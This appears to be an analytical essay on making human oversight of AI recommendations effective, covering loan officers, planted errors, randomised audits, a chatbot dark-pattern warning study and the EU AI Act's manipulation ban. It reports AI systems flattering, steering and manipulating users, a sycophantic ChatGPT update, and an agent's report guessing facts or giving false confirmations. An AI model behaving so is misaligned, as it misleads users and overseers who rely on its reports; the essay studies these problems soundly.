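### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If a loan officer writes down a 10% chance of default before seeing the software's estimate of 20%, the software hasn't anchored the officer's estimate. Judging first is one form of cognitive forcing. Other forms delay the software's answer or show it only when people ask for it.

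In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested steps that force people to think before accepting an AI's advice. In their experiment, 199 people had to replace high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals. People accepted wrong advice less often with a forcing step than when the AI simply explained its answer, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

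Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced when people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Judging first didn't help the doctors in the heart-sound trial either. A gentler version may be more promising. In another study the paper cites, people judged arguments better when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it explained the assessment or gave no assessment.

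An officer who judges a file before seeing the software's recommendation forms the first answer independently, but can abandon it a minute later. Judging first is more useful if the bank keeps both answers. The EDPS suggests asking for a prior decision in tasks that aren't urgent, because this makes automation bias easier to detect. Suppose an officer's first answer differs from the software's on 40 of 200 files, and the officer then switches to the software's answer on 35 of them. The bank can give those 35 files to a colleague who has seen neither answer, to check whether the switches were improvements. This check fails if the officer types a quick guess just to unlock the recommendation, which is quite likely when officers have ten minutes per file.

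### A case for each option

The agents in the Greenfields trial influenced analysts by arguing for one option. Software could instead set out the strongest arguments for approving and for refusing a loan, without recommending either. The baker's file would then open with six years of payments beside the winter accounts, and the officer would have to weigh them.

Some evidence supports this. The "evaluative AI" that helped people resist wrong answers about illegal content worked in a similar way. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about a text they hadn't read, using only arguments and short quotations supplied by people who had. The judges were right 84% of the time when two people defended opposite answers, and 74% of the time when one person argued for a single answer that was wrong half the time. The questions had correct answers and the arguers were human,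 so this is only indirect evidence about close loan decisions.

The software still selects the reasons on both sides, and it can easily present one side better. The bank can randomise which case comes first and check whether reviewers choose the first one more often. Unequal quality is harder to check, since the case for refusal may be more convincing only because refusal is the better decision.

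Presenting both sides can also make a clear case look close. If an applicant has forged their invoices, the officer needs to know that, and a skilful argument for approval doesn't help. Withholding the recommendation also makes decisions less accurate where the software is better than the officer. Two-sided advice therefore seems best kept for cases where both options are defensible. But if the software identifies those cases, its own recommendation can affect which ones get a second argument.

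### Evidence that the software didn't supply

Many systems explain their recommendations, but the explanation comes from the same system the reviewer is supposed to check. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a short, easy explanation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

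A reviewer is better off with a source that the software hasn't interpreted. The loan officer can call the baker. The salon owner can try to book a haircut for Sunday evening, which would be a much faster way to discover that the agent guessed the opening hours than reading its report.

A second reviewer can also supply an independent view. The EDPS calls this the "four-eyes principle" and distinguishes between checking a colleague's decision and judging the case in parallel, with neither person knowing the other's answer. Parallel judgment keeps the reviewers from anchoring on each other, but they can still anchor on the software if both have seen its recommendation.

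Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, even if the two judge independently. Suppose software is right 90% of the time, and each officer reviewing it catches 40% of its errors but overturns 5% of its correct recommendations. Whether a second officer improves accuracy then depends on whether one officer can overturn a recommendation alone or both must agree.

| Rule | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Final accuracy |
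|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| One officer | 40% | 5% | 89.5% |
| Either of two officers can overturn | 64% | 9.75% | 87.6% |
| Both officers must agree to overturn | 16% | 0.25% | 91.4% |

Requiring agreement gives the best accuracy because two careful people rarely make the same unnecessary override. It also leaves 84% of the errors uncorrected, so it would be a bad rule where a missed error could kill someone. The calculation assumes that the officers' mistakes are unrelated. If they have used the same software for years, they will probably miss many of the same errors.

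### Planted errors and practice without AI

Airport security staff look at thousands of harmless bags, so their attention drifts. Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model, inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately shows the screener whether they caught each one.

A bank could likewise plant wrong recommendations, as long as it withdraws them before they affect anyone. Planted errors would keep officers alert and give them the feedback that ordinary lending provides only years later. They would also let the bank estimate *h*, the share of errors that reviewers correct. If officers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, *h* is about 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 50%.

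The estimate depends on which kinds of errors the bank plants. The people checking emissions figures caught confused digits far more often than errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. A bank that plants mostly typing mistakes will therefore overestimate how well its officers catch errors. It should also plant wrongful refusals, since the Greek teachers were less likely to correct a harsh grade if they thought an AI had given it.

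Planted errors may also make officers suspicious of correct recommendations, which raises *f*. If the software is right 99% of the time and the bank adds five planted errors to every 95 ordinary files, officers will see about six errors per 100 files instead of one. Suspicion that suits the test could be excessive for the real work. The bank should therefore count unnecessary overrides as well as errors caught.

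Practising without AI is meant to preserve people's ability to catch errors, which planted errors test. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, because it was concerned they were losing their manual skills. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations that deploy AI agents to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their professional skills. According to the EDPS, people who experience a system's failures during training show less automation bias.

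There is little direct evidence on how much practice people who review AI decisions need. Practising on live cases can also harm the people involved. If an AI is much more accurate than the doctors, a hospital shouldn't switch it off for a tenth of its patients just to keep the doctors in practice. The doctors can practise on old recordings with known diagnoses instead.

### Time and authority to refuse

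An officer may judge a file well and still approve what the software recommends because overriding it is too much trouble. The EDPS gives two government examples. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia, officials were supposed to check the debt notices that the automated system Robodebt produced for welfare recipients. Performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many staff processed them without proper review.

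A bank can remove part of this pressure by changing how it counts files towards the officer's daily target. If an override takes four times as long as an acceptance, it should count as four files. The officer then has no reason to agree just to finish on time.

Fear of blame is harder to remove. The bank could examine a random sample of the refusals that officers accepted as closely as it examines defaults. It could also grant a small random share of the loans it would otherwise narrowly refuse, and see whether those customers repay. That would cost money, but it would give officers evidence that some of the software's refusals are mistakes.

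The Polish and Australian cases show that a lack of time or authority can ruin a review, but not that having both is enough. The officer who worked with the strict software for three years could override it freely but no longer wanted to.

### An audit that randomises the lean

The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how much reviewers depend on automated decisions. Its example is Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, where an audit found that police followed the recommendation in 95% of cases. Auditors would get better evidence of dependence by randomly varying which way the recommendation leans than from this agreement rate.

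Suppose the bank selects 200 closed loan files. Two senior officers who haven't seen the software's recommendations confirm that approving and refusing the loan are both defensible in each file. The software then writes an honest case for approval in 100 files, chosen at random by a computer, and an honest case for refusal in the other 100. Loan officers who have never seen the files then decide them.

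| Software favours | Officers choose A | Officers choose B |
|---|---|---|
| A, in 100 cases | 80 | 20 |
| B, in 100 cases | 30 | 70 |

The influence of the lean is 80% − 30%, or 50 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.061

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 points, on each side, so it runs from 38 to 62 points. That is well above zero, which makes chance a very poor explanation of the result. If no officer goes against the software merely to oppose it, the software's lean determined the outcome in about half of the cases. In every 100 cases, the officers would have approved about 30 and refused about 20 whichever way the software leaned.

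The same audit is too small to detect a true influence of 10 points, because the interval would extend about 14 points each way and include zero. The bank also can't use it to rank its staff, because the interval for an officer who decided 20 of the files would extend nearly 40 points each way. The calculation treats the 200 decisions as independent. If only ten officers made them, the interval should probably be wider, because each officer's decisions will resemble one another.

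The audit is most useful for comparing safeguards, since no particular amount of influence is the right one. The bank could give half the officers a single recommendation and the other half an argument for each option, in random order, and test whether putting an option first influences officers less than recommending it. This would need a larger sample. With 200 cases in each group, a fall in influence from 50 points to 30 would only just be distinguishable from chance.

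Running the audit on live applications would be hard to justify, because with an influence of 50 points, a coin toss would decide about 100 people's loans. The baker is entitled to a reason for being refused, and random assignment isn't one. The bank could reply that the software's lean already decides those cases, and that a coin toss at least wouldn't put seasonal businesses at a disadvantage. That is a fair criticism of the existing system, but it still doesn't give the baker a reason. Nobody should randomise the advice on a live case where a mistake could cause serious harm, as in assessing domestic violence.

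Using closed files protects the applicants but still deceives the officers. The bank should tell them in advance that audits take place, get their agreement, explain each audit afterwards and not discipline anyone over the results. Officers may take more care if they recognise a test, so the bank could mix the files into their ordinary work. Even a perfect audit would miss sycophancy and slow changes in what officers want.

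### Warnings about manipulative conversations

People who use chatbots at home have no employer to audit their decisions. AI Watchdog is a tool that reads a user's chatbot conversations and warns them about "dark patterns", which are ways of steering people against their interests. A cartoon dog beside the chat barks when a separate AI model detects flattery, brand favouritism, claims to human experience, harmful suggestions, or topics the chatbot slips in without being asked.

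Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it on 150 Americans, randomly divided into five groups of 30, in an experiment published in August 2026. Each person used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to use a dark pattern in 10 of its 28 replies. They counted how often people followed the suggestions it steered them toward and how often they clicked a flag to mark a manipulative reply.

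| Help that people received | Followed steered suggestions | Flagged manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| A briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| A warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| A warning they had to answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss reliably reduced how often they followed the chatbot. The researchers had predicted that requiring a written answer would work best, but it didn't reliably differ from either no help or the dismissible warning. This is another disappointing result for cognitive forcing, though the experiment doesn't show that the extra step did harm.

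Noticing manipulation and resisting it seem to be partly separate. Four in five participants flagged nothing. The group that resisted best flagged hardly more than the group without help, and reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect of promotion, and another in which people who recognised the steering still often chose the promoted product. But the flags are an imperfect measure, since someone may see little point in flagging a reply the dog has already barked at.

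The clearest result comes from a choice between two hotels, in which the chatbot described the more expensive, lower-rated one warmly and gave the other a single plain sentence. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible warning. The results for other suggestions are harder to interpret. People accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery, but a compliment doesn't make a suggestion bad, and nobody tested the same suggestions without the compliments.

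The published results also don't establish whether the warnings made people reject good advice. Measured against the script, the tool gave each person in the dismissible-warning group about four false alarms and nearly nine correct ones. People who had become suspicious of every suggestion would also have followed fewer steered ones. In the override formula's terms, the experiment measured something like *h* but not *f*. Participants also had no money at stake, and the effect could be weaker after a month because people tend to ignore warnings they see repeatedly.

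A tool that changes people's decisions without making them more aware of manipulation could also manipulate them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore want independent audits of such tools. They also want the tools to run on the user's own device, because a company that could read every conversation could find out who is easiest to influence.

### Choosing what a feed shows

Feed controls act earlier, by changing what people see. EU law requires a feed option without profiling, but a platform can make it inconvenient to use. Fabbri describes a case against Meta in which the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom argued that this option was hard to find on Facebook and Instagram, and that the apps returned to the profiled feed when users reopened them or moved to another section. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach and to preserve users'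 choice.

A lasting choice is better than one that disappears overnight. But users who turn off the ranking still have to choose between two feeds the company designed, and they still follow the accounts they found through the old feed. Fabbri built a short-video platform with finer controls, which let users set how much of each topic they want, how varied the recommendations are, and how many videos come from each of two algorithms.

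Sliders that adjust a feed are useful to people who know what they want more of, but less so once the feed has changed someone's tastes, because that person will set the sliders to match the new tastes. A platform could let users save their settings and compare them with their current ones a year later, much as a loan officer could reread old memos.

### Training that doesn't reward changing people

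The most direct way to protect people's preferences is to stop rewarding a system for changing them. The bank that trains its software on whether officers accept the software's recommendations could instead train it on whether borrowers repay. The software would then no longer score better when officers became stricter. But the bank sees repayment only on loans it granted, so the software could still be wrong about the businesses the bank refuses.

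Ordinary approvals are also poor training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight feeds back into training. A user who clicks "yes" without reading teaches the system that the action was good.

In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Changing what a system is rewarded for can therefore quickly improve or worsen its behaviour.

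Developers can also ask for ratings later. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues trained models on feedback that took account of the simulated consequences of following the models' advice. These models helped people achieve their goals better than models trained on immediate ratings. Later ratings should reduce the reward for a pleasant lie, such as a false booking confirmation, because the traveller rates it after reaching the airport. They wouldn't protect Bob, who is happy with his conspiracy theories afterwards. Penalising models for changing people's preferences addresses his case more directly, but somebody has to decide which changes are safe.

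Users and reviewers can't inspect these training choices. A bank that buys software can ask the supplier what the software's training rewarded, and whether that included acceptance by people like the bank's officers. It can then check the answer with its own audits.

### Proof before an agency uses the system

To remedy empty oversight policies, Ben Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show empirical support for the form of human oversight it proposes. The public would then review both justifications, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

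A city that wants to buy fraud-detection software would first have to test its officials. It could give them 200 old accusations, half of them false. If they dismissed 52 of the 100 false accusations and 48 of the 100 true ones, they would be almost useless as a safeguard. The city would then have to improve the software, find a better check or abandon the purchase.

A single test before adoption isn't enough, because officials take more care during a test and a supplier may change the software a month later. The agency should repeat it after major updates. Officials who work without the software have rarely had to prove their accuracy, so the requirement may also seem unfair. An agency can address this by including them in the test. If they make more false accusations than the software produces, that is a reason to use the software, but it doesn't show that officials will catch its mistakes.

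Green's requirement would be much weaker if the agency could test itself in private. Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which the EDPS summarises, would help keep the evidence reliable. Laux assumes that overseers may be biased or self-interested, and so calls for limited terms or rotation, decisions by more than one person, legal accountability and publication of how well the oversight performed in tests.

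Gaube and colleagues add that organisations should divide oversight between people who check individual outputs, people who watch the system's overall behaviour, and people who enforce the rules. Somebody would then be responsible for adding up disagreements, a job nobody had in the heart-sound trial.

### The people around the reviewer

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of human oversight depends more on relationships between people than on the interaction between one person and one machine, which much of the research focuses on. Professionals develop expertise partly by asking colleagues, arguing with them and dealing with the people their decisions affect. A confident risk score may make an officer feel no need to ask anyone. Banks also worries that professionals who get used to agreeable AI will become less tolerant of criticism from colleagues.

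On Banks's account, a bank could protect its officers' independent judgment by having them discuss difficult files every week, before anyone reveals the software's recommendation. Banks also wants developers to study how professionals work together, as well as consult individual experts. A developer who spent a week at a branch might learn, for example, that officers rarely have time to read past the first page of a file.

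Banks's piece is a theoretical argument, and its claim that AI isolates professionals is mostly a prediction. Colleagues can also reinforce one another's mistakes, especially if they all use the same software. Still, Banks identifies a source of evidence that an override button doesn't provide. A new colleague, or a baker who asks why the answer has changed, may be the first to alert an officer that the office has become stricter.

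### The EU ban on manipulative AI

The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act already apply, unlike the oversight duties in Article 14. One prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and so cause significant harm. Another covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation.

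The thresholds for a ban are high. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a leaflet from the Danish digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), lists three conditions that must all be met. The system must use at least one of the harmful techniques, get people to do something they would not otherwise have done, and cause significant harm. Harm can be significant because it is serious for one person or because it affects many.

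The overpriced hotel in Paris would probably not meet the harm condition, although the same trick could if it cost millions of travellers money. The bank's software would probably not meet the first condition, because it states its recommendation openly and gives true reasons. Its influence on 500 officers would then be legal under Article 5 even if it ruined sound bakeries. Under the Act's preamble, a company need not intend the harm, which makes it easier to apply the ban to systems that learn to manipulate by themselves. But a regulator would still have to identify a banned technique, and the experiments on hidden aims suggest that much of an AI's influence doesn't depend on such techniques.

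A regulator would also struggle to prove that a person would otherwise have chosen differently. An experiment that randomises the AI's lean could show this for a group, but not for a particular customer. The European Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025. *Vejledning om forbud mod AI der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker*, from Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, splits one condition in those guidelines into three, so a regulator has more points to establish separately in a Danish case.

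Enforcement has only just begun. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but according to the European Commission, the rules for enforcing them did not apply until 2 August 2026. Member states had to name a national contact point by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of 27 on the Commission's list in March 2026.

Denmark was quicker, becoming the first member state to adopt national legislation implementing the AI Act, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*. In September 2026, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced that the agency had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, including in telemarketing. These inspections covered banned practices in general, so they aren't necessarily evidence of action against manipulation.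 Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified incidents at AI laboratories, rather than manipulation, as the first enforcement test for the Act as a whole.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the newest ban in Article 5, which covers AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The same maximum applies to manipulation. This gives a company that deliberately deceives vulnerable customers a strong reason to stop, if a regulator can prove the case, but there is little risk of an Article 5 fine for a company whose honest-sounding software slowly makes loan officers stricter.
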